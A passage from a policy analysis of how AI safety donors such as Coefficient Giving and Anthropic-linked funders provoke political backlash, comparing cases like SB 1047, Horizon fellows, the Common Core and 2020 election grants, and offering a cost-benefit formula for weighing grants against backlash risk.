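These donors' grants are much better evidence of their motives than anyone's denials, and they would be a strange way to raise the value of Anthropic shares. Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored a stricter bill than Anthropic wanted. Tallinn, who led the company's 2021 funding round, lists speed limits on AI development and off-switches among his priorities, and either could cost Anthropic a great deal. According to the EA Crux Project, another unofficial site, that round valued the company at $550 million before the new money, so even a small stake would now be worth billions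 if Tallinn kept it.

The ties could do more harm in the other direction, by making the safety movement dependent on Anthropic. Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main vehicles for the new AI fortunes. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* found that organisations hoping for the money still remember how FTX's collapse forced some grantees to return theirs. A group that relies on gifts from Anthropic's staff may also hesitate to criticise the company. METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, takes no money from AI companies, but such a policy doesn't necessarily rule out gifts from the companies' employees.

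### What would show that a fellow changed a policy

Horizon says it doesn't choose fellows' offices or tell them what to support. Critics therefore need better evidence than the fact that a fellow worked in a senator's office while it drafted a bill. They would have to show what the senator wanted before the fellow arrived, which passages the fellow wrote, and that those passages moved the bill towards the donor's position and survived review by senior staff. Emails and early drafts might settle this, but critics can't use the Freedom of Information Act to get them because it doesn't apply to Congress.

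A statistical test of whether fellows influence the AI bills an office writes could compare offices that got a fellow with offices that wanted one and narrowly missed out. Comparing all offices with and without fellows would be misleading, because offices that care about AI are more likely both to request a fellow and to write AI bills. However, the Washington Examiner counted only 15 fellows in congressional offices in 2025, so even the better comparison could detect only a very large effect.

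Nothing published about Horizon comes close to meeting this standard. The offices of Senators Richard Blumenthal and Jim Banks would not say whether their fellows had worked on the bills in question, so it is not known whether they did. The 2023 RAND recording is stronger evidence of influence, but it concerned a think tank advising the White House from outside.

Technical staff may also affect policy in a direction the critics don't expect. In a discussion of staff whose salaries industry pays, a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that an office with more technical expertise is sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme kinds of regulation. Brendan Bordelon, who wrote the Politico story about Horizon, reported in a second 2023 article, cited by Wei and colleagues, that companies such as Google and Microsoft were funding key congressional staff in the AI debate. If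 Horizon's fellows count as a form of capture, these industry-funded staff do too.

### Absorbing one group's view

The legal scholar James Kwak developed the idea of cultural capture, a form of influence that needs no bribe or promise of a job, to explain why American regulators were so lenient with banks before the 2008 financial crisis. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2013) argues that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially. ProMarket quotes Kwak's argument that the financial sector won regulators over partly by convincing them that deregulation was in the public interest.

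The safety movement has some of these advantages. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the most famous scientists in the field, and two of RAND's leading voices on AI had worked in the Biden White House. Company executives have them too. One person told Wei and colleagues that elected officials like to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

Kwak concedes that cultural capture is hard to prove because every regulatory decision has too many possible causes to isolate one (*Cultural Capture in Black and White*, 2016). He also found it hard to separate from "plain old ideology" (*Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, 2013). An experiment might help if researchers gave legislative staff the same memo about AI risk under different authors' names and tested whether a famous name or a shared background made it more convincing. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI policy.

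Critics have supported the charge mostly with argument. In *AI Safety*, Deepak P. (2024) argues that governments and corporations dominate the excitement about AI safety, that it has already influenced some regulation for the worse, and that it may give harmful systems "a veneer of safety".

Officials do seem to have listened. In September 2023, RAND's Jeff Alstott testified to a Senate panel about AI and biological weapons, and Republican senator Mitt Romney said testimony like his had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Romney heard the argument in public and could question the witness, so this looks more like persuasion than capture. Politico also reported that researchers affiliated with effective altruism largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. The capture accusation may fit Britain better than the United States, although Britain's planned AI bill has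 since been delayed.

Extinction risk has not crowded out other concerns in American AI policy, as some feared it would. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, and most state AI bills deal with other subjects.

Leach found that senators had absorbed the ideas of a different group, the AI industry. She read the transcripts of six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and looked for beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators repeated. Senators accepted that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop its development and that American companies had to stay ahead of China. They often dropped the companies' caveats. For example, Altman said that current systems couldn't yet help to cure cancer, but Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive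 uses".

Blumenthal also told a panel of Bengio, Dario Amodei and the computer scientist Stuart Russell that he didn't think a pause in AI development was "going to happen", though Bengio and Russell had both signed the letter asking for one. Blumenthal still took their warning seriously, since he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Leach concludes that he wouldn't consider slowing AI down, which seems too harsh, because he proposed licensing with Josh Hawley that September. Her study can't show where a senator got an idea, and she was looking for ideas that served industry. Even so, her findings make it hard to argue that the safety movement's view had become the only one in the Senate.

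### Does industry's money capture more?

Many academics think the danger of capture comes mainly from AI companies. Wei and colleagues' interview study is the most detailed account of how it might happen. In January and February 2024, Wei held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers at a foundation. Most were American, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

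| Channel of industry influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried about weak rules or none at all, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks and Andreessen warn about. The study is small and its sample wasn't random. The interviews also predate the AI super PACs, so donations would probably rank higher today.

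The study also covered only influence by companies, so it can't show whether donors have captured anything. Wei was a fellow at RAND, which had received $15.5 million from Open Philanthropy the year before. Unnamed RAND supporters funded the work, according to the paper. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but a critic of safety donors could fairly ask for someone else to do the same kind of study on those donors.

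Newer research has also mostly looked at companies. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and ways of evading or reinterpreting the law. Birhane and colleagues call the situation an emergency, but they also say that their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs. News articles record what journalists noticed, and the list includes companies' arguments against regulation as well as their breaches of the law.

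Tran and colleagues tested more directly whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, as some scholars suspect. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal requests about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Public comments alone therefore don't seem to give companies an information advantage. The study doesn't cover private meetings or show which comments changed a policy.

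Companies also pay for much of the research that officials rely on. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites a finding that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for or received money from a big technology company. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article, argues that officials who don't understand AI turn to the dominant companies for help, and that these companies have their own interests. On that view, a well-meant safety law can increase the companies' power because the regulator needs their advice to apply it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that lawyers, doctors and universities might also capture an AI regulator to protect their work from AI.

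AI companies are far ahead of safety donors in ordinary lobbying. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. In elections, however, Public First says it spent more on the 2026 midterms than Leading the Future reported. About half of the money Public First had raised came from Anthropic, which Birhane and colleagues classify as part of "Big AI". Whether safety donors or AI companies have more political money therefore depends partly on which group Anthropic is counted with, and the critics disagree about that.

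## What makes backlash larger or smaller

An accusation that a donor had bought influence did no measurable harm to Horizon's fellowships, but a similar accusation against Zuckerberg and Chan led 29 states to restrict private election grants. A funder can decide what to disclose, whom to support and how much to ask for, though it can't control how opponents react. The seven cases and the research on lobbying give some idea of which of these decisions affect the size of the backlash.

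### The seven cases side by side

| Case | Funder's visibility | Opponents already organised? | Concentrated costs? | Owned by one party? | Lost | Recovered later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon fellows, 2023 | Low until Politico's articles | Hardly | None | No | Some reputation | Placements continued and the programme grew |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Known to insiders, less to voters | Yes, AI companies and investors | Yes, on a few large developers | Democratic author, but a split party | The bill, including its duty of care | Safety plans and whistleblower protection in 2025, an auditing framework in 2026 |
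| AI election spending and preemption, 2025–26 | High, though many donors stayed anonymous | Yes, super PACs and the White House | Yes, on AI developers | No | Bores's primary, Utah's frontier bill | Wiener and Rutinel won seats in Congress |
| Attacks on effective altruism, 2026 | Very high | Yes, the administration and its allies | Yes, if companies had to slow down | No | Some reputation; no known official penalty | A truce for Anthropic's chief executive, but not for the nonprofits |
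| Ford Foundation, 1967–69 | Very high | Yes, members of Congress | Yes, on incumbents and some teachers | No | Political freedom for all private foundations | Lower tax on investment income; the political limits remain |
| Common Core, 2009–15 | Modest until 2014 | Not at first | Yes, on teachers whose evaluations used the tests | Both parties at first, later linked to Obama | The name, shared tests, federal incentives | Most of the content, in most states |
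| Election grants, 2020 | Very high | Yes, Republicans and conservative groups | None in money, but Republicans feared losing votes | Democrats, in critics' eyes | Freedom to make such grants in 29 states | Very little |

Funders suffered the most lasting losses when the people they angered could also write the rules. Members of Congress thought the Ford Foundation's money threatened their seats, and Republican legislators thought Zuckerberg's money had helped defeat their candidate for president. Neither the Cleveland registration drive nor the 2020 grants imposed a compliance cost on any company. A funder that looks only at which businesses would bear a policy's costs will therefore miss the opponents best placed to retaliate.

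The funder's fame is a less reliable guide to the size of the backlash. The White House attacked effective altruism by name but apparently took no official action against its donors. Three states decided to drop the Common Core before most people knew what Gates had paid for.

Opponents may do more lasting damage by restricting a funder's methods than by defeating its bill. Much of SB 1047 and the Common Core survived in some form, while the 1969 limits on foundations' political grants and nearly all the election-grant bans remain. A defeated policy usually still has supporters who want it for their own reasons, but hardly any voters will campaign to restore a way for billionaires to spend money. The AI cases are too recent to be strong evidence for this.

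All seven cases were chosen because they provoked opposition or accusations, so they can't show how often policy grants do so. They also can't show that a shared feature, such as a well-known donor, makes backlash more likely, because many well-known donors may have made similar grants without backlash. Few of Coefficient's AI safety grants have individually become controversial. A better test would be to take a random sample of policy grants, record their features before anyone knew the outcomes, and then count how many provoked backlash.

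### Which policies provoke a reaction

The political scientist Eric Patashnik argues in *Countermobilization* (2023) that policies provoke backlash when they impose losses, overreach or challenge arrangements that people are attached to. In his theory, opponents need a motive, the means to organise and a political opportunity. The opportunity usually comes from politicians or groups who expect to gain by taking up the complaint. He also explained the theory in *How backlash came to define American politics* (2024), an episode of Brown University's podcast Trending Globally.

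The Common Core had critics from the beginning, but it met little resistance until Tea Party groups organised the opposition and Republican governors saw an advantage in changing sides. Horizon's critics had a motive and coverage in a national newspaper, but no politician seems to have seen much to gain from campaigning against congressional fellows.

A backlash lasts when a policy is identified with one party. Patashnik's main example is the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. He says that when one party treats a law as its signature achievement and the other rejects it completely, the parties keep the fight going because they are good at organising it. Republicans gained more than 60 House seats in 2010 and attacked the law for years, though they never repealed it. AI safety isn't identified with either party yet. If Democrats adopt it after their 2026 victories,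 Republicans will have more reason to oppose even a bill that does their supporters no harm.

Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, coded 1,932 New York Times articles from 1960 to 2019 that used the word "backlash" about domestic policy, to see whether backlash had become more common. The annual count peaked at 171 in 1964 and rose again to 102 in 2017. In the 1960s the articles were mostly about civil rights, but by the 2010s they covered many subjects, including health care, trade and immigration. Most of the episodes came from the right, which he attributes to most policy changes expanding the government's role. The count partly reflects how readily journalists used the word, so the spread across subjects is better evidence than the totals.

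Patashnik defines backlash broadly, as any widely noticed resistance to a policy change, even if it doesn't weaken the policy. SoRelle (2025), in a review of *Countermobilization*, doubts that an interest group protecting its income should count, since many theories already predict that behavior. She would reserve the term for resistance by people who fear losing status. In one of the book's cases, conservatives in North Carolina fought legal protections for transgender people, even though the protections cost them no money or benefits.

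Her distinction is useful to AI safety donors. Meta objected to SB 1047 over costs and liability, which an amendment can reduce. The phrase "Americanism, not effective altruism" is a complaint about who gets to decide, so changing a computing threshold won't resolve it.

SoRelle also notes that the book includes policies that provoked no backlash, such as a bailout of savings and loan associations and an extension of welfare benefits to people with felony drug convictions. Patashnik can compare these with the backlashes, but he chose both sets of cases, so they don't measure how common backlash is.

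### How opposing lobbies answer each other

Lobbyists spend much of their time on legislators who already agree with them. *Counteractive Lobbying* (Austen-Smith and Wright, 1994) proposed that they do this to stop the other side from winning those legislators over. In its model, a group lobbies a friendly senator only after an opposing group starts lobbying her, to counter what the opponent has told her. The paper tested this on the fight over Robert Bork's failed nomination to the Supreme Court in 1987. If the model is right, a new safety lobby will draw in industry lobbyists who would otherwise have stayed away, and each side will spend part of its budget counteracting the other.

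Frank Baumgartner and Beth Leech soon criticized the theory in the same journal, and *Theory and evidence for counteractive lobbying* (1996) responded to them. The Bork nomination was also an unusually public fight, so it is a doubtful guide to an ordinary bill. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) pointed out that the model predicts the most lobbying of undecided legislators and almost none of a group's closest allies. Most studies find that lobbyists concentrate on their allies and seldom approach the undecided.

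Hall and Deardorff think lobbying mostly consists of doing free work for legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. A legislator cares about more issues than her staff can handle, so a lobbyist who supplies research, drafts and political intelligence lets her do more on a shared issue without having to change her mind. This also explains why congressional offices welcome think tanks that have no campaign money to offer.

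A Horizon fellow is almost literally such a subsidy, though Horizon says it has no policy aims. On this theory, a fellow mainly helps an office do more of what it already wanted to do about AI. Opponents would then face an ally of the safety movement who has more staff time, rather than a wavering vote they could win back.

Evidence for counteractive lobbying is stronger in court. *Counteractive Lobbying in the U.S. Supreme Court* (Solowiej and Collins 2009) studied briefs that outside groups filed between 1953 and 2001 and found strong support for the idea that groups file to neutralise their opponents. This finding may not apply to legislation, because a bill may have no organised opponent, whereas every court case has two sides.

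Little research has directly examined how competing lobbies affect each other's chances, according to *Competitive Lobbying in the Influence Production Process* (Egerod and Junk, 2022). The paper starts from a model by the economist Gary Becker, in which two camps push policy in opposite directions. If one camp adds pressure and the other can afford to respond, both spend more and the balance hardly moves. If the other has run out of money or can't adapt in time, the first gains an advantage. Using data that included 50 policy issues in five European countries, Egerod and Junk found that whatever strengthens one side lowers its opponents' success.

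AI companies and their investors can nearly always afford to respond to a safety campaign, so doubling its budget may mostly lead both sides to spend more. According to Stan, Coefficient's chief executive expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, but the listings would also enrich people who oppose regulation.

Defending the status quo may also be cheaper than changing it. *Informational Lobbying*, a review posted on an effective altruism forum, gives a 70% probability that a dollar spent against a proposal achieves more than a dollar spent for it, and a 65% probability that lobbying works better when the public isn't paying attention. These are personal estimates, and the review warns that the evidence on lobbying is poor. If the first claim is true, safety groups had an advantage in fighting the federal moratorium on state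 AI laws, as industry did in fighting SB 1047.

### Disclosing grants early

Research on companies suggests that hiding a sponsor works until someone finds out. *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment that tested campaigns by groups whose names disguised their corporate backers. The campaigns moved opinion on the issue and improved people's view of the group. When the researchers revealed the deception, those gains faded and people thought worse of the corporate sponsors. In PR Watch's *Tracking the Front Group "Boomerang"*, Pfau acknowledged that the experiment couldn't show how long the damage would last. He also suspected that journalists rarely expose such groups, which would explain why companies keep using them.

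The market evidence is more mixed. *Going Dark* (Guedhami, Knill and colleagues, 2025) studied companies that leaks had exposed as donors to three political groups that kept their donors' names private. It compared each company's market value relative to its assets with that of similar companies, for two years before and after the leak. Donors to the two groups that mostly supported candidates gained 3.7%, while donors to the third, which had paid for attack advertisements against President Obama, lost 14.4%. Exposure also hurt more when a company's secret giving contradicted its public giving. The damage therefore seems to depend on what the money paid for and whether it makes the donor look hypocritical.

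Neither study covers philanthropies, which have no share price and usually care more about access to officials than about public opinion. A reporter is also much more likely to investigate a rich AI donor than someone is to leak a trade group's files.

The dispute over Public First Action's donors is about hypocrisy, because the group names accountability and transparency as its top policy issue but keeps most of its own donors private. Transformer called this ironic and noted that Leading the Future's super PAC named all its donors, although its nonprofit arm does not have to disclose them. Michael Cohen, the largest of the network's publicly known donors, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard", and Transformer agreed that it is common in Washington. That defence is reasonable for an ordinary lobby but weaker for a movement that asks companies to publish more than the law requires.

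Smaller groups are also criticised for not naming their donors. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* attacked Irreplaceable because its website listed none. The group was hiring student organisers at $2,000 a week for walkouts against AI. The article is hostile and offers little evidence, but a list of donors would have removed its main point.

Disclosure helps opponents trace whom a funder supports, as Coefficient has found. It also exposes donors to retaliation, which an individual donor could reasonably worry about after OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics. It doesn't prevent backlash either, since Zuckerberg and Chan faced it even though they announced their grants themselves. Its main benefit is that it removes the accusation of concealment, but only if the disclosure comes before a reporter calls. Horizon's deleted passage about shared interests made a better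 story for Politico than it would have if it had stayed online.

### Supporting a wider range of organisations

Leicht thinks AI safety money provokes more opposition than necessary because it passes through so few organisations. Opponents can point to a tight cluster of groups with similar founders and opinions, and raise money and run advertisements against it. He wants many separate groups with different politics. A candidate on the unorthodox right might listen to a safety donor, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist might want to talk about catastrophic risk but avoid any group close to an AI company. If every political camp received safety money, no party would gain much by attacking it, and groups that openly disagreed would look less like one influence campaign.

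He acknowledges that the groups would sometimes fight each other in Congress, and that experienced political operatives would agree with donors on the goal but refuse to take orders on tactics. New groups would also need years of work, respected senior staff and tested messages before they could spend large sums effectively, so he urges donors to start well before the 2028 presidential primaries.

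The argument for concentrating donations on the existing coalition is that Democrats will write any serious AI law and can't pass one if labour unions and child-safety groups oppose it, so donors should back that coalition fully. Leicht answers that once a group has persuaded some lawmakers to care, further money mostly goes into expensive contests like the $19 million effort for Bores. He supports this with argument and recent examples, not data, and admits to some bias because he liked a federal draft that the leading safety groups fought.

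The Common Core shows a weakness in Leicht's plan. Gates funded groups across the political spectrum, which helped the standards pass quickly but didn't stop the later revolts among teachers and Republicans. Critics treated the breadth of the grants as proof that Gates had bought everyone. Twenty organisations with one main donor would invite the same accusation. The diversity Leicht wants would therefore have to include donors, and Coefficient can encourage other donors but can't supply them by itself.

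Bipartisan funding also means paying people who oppose the funder's other causes. A conservative group that takes AI risk seriously may want to cut foreign aid, and a donor that also buys mosquito nets would find it hard to explain funding the group to its other grantees.

### Letting a broader coalition lead

Safety groups won their clearest federal victory, the 99–1 Senate vote against the moratorium, as part of a coalition whose members mostly cared about other issues. It included voters, unions and conservative broadcasters that a few AI donors could never have provided, and this breadth made it hard to dismiss as a billionaire's project. In California, SB 1047's sponsors included an economic justice group, but critics still focused on the Center for AI Safety, so a partner may not help much if the funder's own grantee remains the bill's most visible supporter.

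A foundation that joins such an alliance gives up some control, as the safety groups did when they promised their allies to oppose preemption. It should expect to defend laws it doesn't much care about and to turn down some deals it would have liked. The final bill may cover chatbots and hiring software but leave out catastrophic risk.

### Firewalls between donors and fellows

When Politico wrote about Horizon, the organization already had the usual protections, which were meant to stop a donor from giving fellows instructions. But a donor is more likely to gain influence through the selection of fellows.

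A stronger firewall would cover the selection of fellows. The programme could publish its selection criteria and keep old versions online, use a selection panel with no ties to the donor, and tell everyone a fellow works with who pays the fellow's salary. It could also cap any one donor's share of the budget, which would make it more like the scientific societies whose fellows attract little attention.

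Each of these measures has a drawback. A panel that ignores the donor's interests may choose excellent people who would rather work on other issues, such as broadband. A cap on the main donor's share shrinks the programme unless others give more, and Horizon's other early supporters seem to have given far less than Open Philanthropy. The strictest rule, keeping fellows off any issue their funder cares about, would remove most of an AI donor's reason to fund them.

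### Starting with a narrower bill

SB 53 required less than SB 1047 and met less resistance. *Limiting Policy Backlash* (Patashnik 2019) lists eight ways to prevent backlash, including dividing opponents' interests and winning over members of the other party. SB 53's revenue threshold divides opponents, because exempt start-ups have less reason to join Google in fighting the law. SB 1047's thresholds worked less well, since they exempted nearly all the founders who campaigned against the bill.

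Changing the policy tool can also reduce backlash, because paying companies to do something makes fewer enemies than ordering them to. Patashnik told Trending Globally that the 2009–10 plan to cap carbon emissions and trade permits failed partly because voters feared higher electricity bills, and that the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 avoided a similar backlash by paying for clean energy instead. But subsidies don't guarantee that a policy will last, and in 2025 a Republican Congress ended or shortened many of the Act's. The closest equivalents in AI policy are probably money for government testing and public computing such as CalCompute, and neither would stop a careless company from releasing a dangerous model.

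The main drawback of a narrow bill is that it asks less of companies. SB 53, for example, has no duty of care. Patashnik warns that fear of backlash can make policymakers timid. Asking for little may also give up a bargaining advantage, if companies accepted SB 53 partly because they remembered SB 1047. And a narrow bill can still meet strong opposition. California's chatbot bill for children threatened a product that companies were already selling, and they fought it hard.

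### Staying out of elections

Charitable foundations can't support candidates, so the choice of whether to do so belongs mostly to rich individuals and advocacy groups. Abstaining would spare them the headlines and the angry incumbents. It would also deprive opponents of an easy comparison between the two sides' money, like the one Lasher made in his victory speech.

But abstaining from spending would not have protected Bores, because Leading the Future attacked him first. Much of the safety money came in reply, much as Austen-Smith and Wright would have predicted. In Becker's terms, a safety movement that refuses to spend can't respond, and its opponents would need only a few victories like Fairshake's to convince legislators that sponsoring an AI bill is dangerous.

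A funder could limit itself to defending legislators whom industry has already attacked, and not back challengers or candidates for open seats. This would still give sponsors of safety bills some protection, and industry would have attacked first in each race. But it would let opponents choose the races, which can be expensive, as the Bores race showed.

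## Pricing backlash before making a grant

Disclosure, broad coalitions and narrow bills can all make backlash less likely, but each requires a funder to give something up. To decide whether a precaution is worthwhile, or whether to make the grant at all, the funder has to weigh the policy the grant might win against the damage a backlash might do. A short formula covers most of this comparison, though nobody can measure its terms well.

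### The formula and an invented example

net value = Δp·V − (q1 − q0)·L − S

Δp is how much the grant raises the chance that the policy passes, and V is what the policy would be worth. A hostile outcome, such as a federal law that stops states from regulating AI, has probability q0 without the grant and q1 with it. L is the loss from that outcome. S is the expected spillover damage to the funder's other grants, grantees and causes.

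The difference q1 − q0 expresses attributable backlash as a probability. Opposition that would have arisen without the grant raises q0 and q1 equally, so it cancels out.

Suppose a funder is considering a grant to support a state AI bill. All the numbers here are invented, and one unit is the good the funder could do by spending $1 million elsewhere. The grant raises the bill's chances by 5 percentage points, and the law would be worth 100 units. The grant also raises the chance of federal preemption from 30% to 34%, and preemption would do 80 units of harm. Spillover does another 0.5 units of harm.

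| What the funder counts | Calculation | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Only the policy gain | 0.05 × 100 | +5.0 |
| The gain, attributable backlash and spillover | 5 − 0.04 × 80 − 0.5 | +1.3 |
| The gain, all opposition and spillover | 5 − 0.34 × 80 − 0.5 | −22.7 |

With these numbers, the grant is worth making if it costs less than $1.3 million. A funder that ignored backlash would pay up to $5 million for it, and one that blamed the grant for all the opposition would reject it at any price. The second mistake is tempting after a defeat, because the funder can see the opposition but not how much of it would have occurred without the grant. For AI regulation, the fights over Colorado's discrimination law and California's chatbot bills suggest that q0 is well above zero.

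Excluding its own cost, the grant breaks even when q1 − q0 is about 5.6 percentage points (4.5 ÷ 80). A $1 million cost lowers the break-even point to about 4.4 points.

The formula can also compare two versions of a grant. A narrower bill might be worth only 60 units, but if the grant raised its chances by 8 percentage points and the risk of preemption by 1, the net value would be 4.8 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 3.5 units, which is more than for the ambitious bill.

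Most campaigns risk several hostile outcomes, so a funder should calculate (q1 − q0)·L for each and add the results, without counting any loss twice. For example, if preemption would cancel the new state law, that loss can go into L or reduce V, but not both. The second term can also be a gain, because a grant can make a hostile outcome less likely, so that q1 is lower than q0. Money spent fighting the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws presumably had this effect.

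### When opponents respond with money

A funder that estimates Δp from its opponents' current spending will overstate the gain from its own money, because opponents can spend more in response. A contest model associated with the economist Gordon Tullock gives the size of this overstatement.

If the funder spends x and its opponent spends y, the funder's chance of winning is x/(x+y). The opponent values winning at W and sees what the funder has spent before choosing y. It keeps adding money until the last dollar raises its expected winnings by just one dollar, which happens when Wx/(x+y)² = 1. Solving for y gives

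y = √(Wx) − x

Suppose that W is $400 million and the funder raises its spending from $4 million to $16 million.

| Funder spends | Opponent spends | Funder's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $36 million | 10% |
| $16 million | $36 million, if it doesn't respond | 31% |
| $16 million | $64 million, if it responds | 20% |

The opponent's response cuts the gain from 21 percentage points to 10. Substituting that response into x/(x+y) gives the funder a chance of √(x/W), so it has to quadruple its spending to double its chance. The opponent's spending rises until the funder spends $100 million, when each side has an even chance. Beyond that, the opponent spends less as the funder spends more.

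A funder that overlooks its opponent's response can waste most of its money. Say the funder values winning at $100 million and assumes that its opponent will keep spending $36 million. Its best choice would then seem to be to spend $24 million, for a 40% chance of winning and an expected profit of $16 million. But the opponent would raise its spending to about $74 million, cutting the funder's chance to about 24% and its expected profit to about $0.5 million. Had the funder anticipated this, it would have spent $6.25 million and made an expected profit of the same amount.

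The same mistake could reverse the decision in the invented example. Suppose the 5-point rise in the bill's chances was estimated as if opponents would not respond. If their response halved the rise, the net value would fall from +1.3 to −1.2.

Among other simplifications, the model treats the opponent as a single player, but each real company would prefer that its rivals pay for the lobbying. If four companies each had $100 million at stake and didn't cooperate, together they would spend $16 million against the funder's $4 million, instead of the $36 million they would spend acting as one. A trade association or a super PAC helps them cooperate, so a campaign that leads its opponents to build one does more harm than the contest over a single bill would suggest. The organisation can also fight other bills, which raises q1 for those.

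A dollar also buys the same influence for both sides in the model. Opponents' money may buy more, as Leicht argues. If each of the opponent's dollars bought as much influence as four of the funder's, the funder's $16 million would buy only a 10% chance, and the opponent would need to spend $36 million to keep the chance that low.

The model leaves out public opinion and a governor's preferences, which can matter more than money. The order of moves can also differ from the model's, as in the Bores race, where Leading the Future attacked first. The model also leaves out rising prices. According to Leicht, many early donors in the 2026 elections felt that their money had gone into an escalating conflict that enriched campaign operatives and made advertisements more expensive.

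### Estimating the gain

The easiest starting point for estimating Δp is a base rate, the share of similar attempts that succeeded. State legislatures enacted about 12% of the AI bills introduced in 2025. A funder could adjust that figure for the state, the governor and how much the bill requires to estimate the chance of passage, then estimate how much the grant would change it. If another donor would pay for the same campaign anyway, both Δp and q1 − q0 shrink towards zero.

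Coefficient Giving already calculates the first term of the formula for some policy grants. *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an example from Coefficient's Dylan Matthews about the Jones Act, a century-old law that reserves shipping between American ports for American ships. Coefficient's global health and wellbeing teams require each dollar to produce 1,000 units of benefit. Matthews wrote that, by that standard, they would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing the act ten years early. In this example, Δp is 0.01 and V is equivalent to about $170 million of grant money.

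Matthews's figure covers only the economic gain. It leaves out the environmental benefits and how shipowners, shipyards and maritime unions might respond, so it isn't a full appraisal of a grant. An estimate like this is a good starting point for including both, because the hard work of valuing the policy is already done.

The Jones Act also shows how a funder might estimate W, the opponents' stake. In March 2026 the government broadly waived the act for petroleum products because of the war with Iran. Balsa Research, a small group that Mowshowitz advises, tracked the ships and found that the protected fleet stayed fully employed even as dozens of foreign tankers entered the trade. If that held after repeal, shipowners would have less to lose than they fear. But Balsa campaigns for reform, and a temporary wartime waiver for one type of cargo is limited evidence of what repeal would do.

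### Estimating the risk and the loss

Base rates for hostile outcomes are much harder to find. A funder can't estimate them from the seven cases compared earlier, since all of them involved opposition or accusations. It could instead list every attempt to pass the hostile rule it fears. For a broad federal ban on state AI laws, the list would include the moratorium and the renewed effort in November 2025, both of which failed.

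Two failed attempts don't mean the risk is zero. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives one success in four attempts, or 25%. That 25% is a reasonable first guess for q0, but it comes mostly from the imaginary cases, so almost any good evidence should change it.

Forecasts can supply some of that evidence, provided they come from people outside the funder's circle. A grantmaker who likes a proposal and a grantee who wants the money will both tend to underestimate its risks. There is less reason to expect this bias from former legislative staff from both parties, lobbyists who have worked for the affected companies, and forecasters with no ties to the movement. The funder should ask each of them separately how likely the hostile outcome is with the grant and without it.

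Forecasters who are asked how likely a backlash is with and without the grant may assume that a cautious funder would only go ahead when the politics looked favourable. Their forecast for "with the grant" would then be too low. Asking them to imagine that a coin toss will decide the grant removes this problem. Only the forecast that matches the funder's actual decision can be checked.

Opponents' plans are useful too, but a funder has to put them in the right term. The money Leading the Future plans to spend in the 2028 elections mostly belongs in q0, since it will come whether or not a particular donor funds a particular bill. If the grant would make the bill's sponsor the network's next target, the added danger belongs in q1. Letters to legislators can show which clause an opponent cares about most. The White House's letter calling Utah's frontier AI bill "unfixable" suggested that amendments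 would not have ended its opposition.

L depends on how long a hostile rule would last and whom it would affect. A three-year freeze on state AI laws would do less damage than the ten-year moratorium that Republicans first proposed, and even less if it came with strong federal duties. L also includes other people's losses. The 1969 limits applied to thousands of foundations that had made no controversial grants, so a funder that counted only the damage to itself would have left out nearly all of L.

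### Old grants and the price of spillover

S is the easiest term to overlook because the damage may come years later and from an unrelated programme. In 2026 Fox News attacked Coefficient for criminal-justice grants it had stopped making in 2021, when it was still called Open Philanthropy. The programme gave $130 million over six years. Curtis Schube of the Center to Advance Security in America, an advocacy group, accused Coefficient of quietly supporting "all kinds of radical projects", including efforts to defund the police.

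| Recipient | Amount | Why it drew attention |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance for Safety and Justice | $11.75 million | Largest recipient; wants community programmes to replace imprisonment |
| JustLeadershipUSA | $4.44 million | Compares the criminal justice system to slavery |
| Color of Change and affiliates | $3.26 million | Campaigned to defund the police |
| Fair and Just Prosecution | $3 million | Praised Illinois for ending cash bail |
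| People's Action | $1.93 million | Called in January 2026 for defunding immigration enforcement |
| American Conservative Union | $612,000 | Coefficient cited it as evidence of bipartisan giving |
| National Bail Fund Network | $404,800 | Some people its funds had bailed out later committed violent crimes |
| Free Migration Project | $24,000 | Wants to abolish the immigration enforcement agency ICE |

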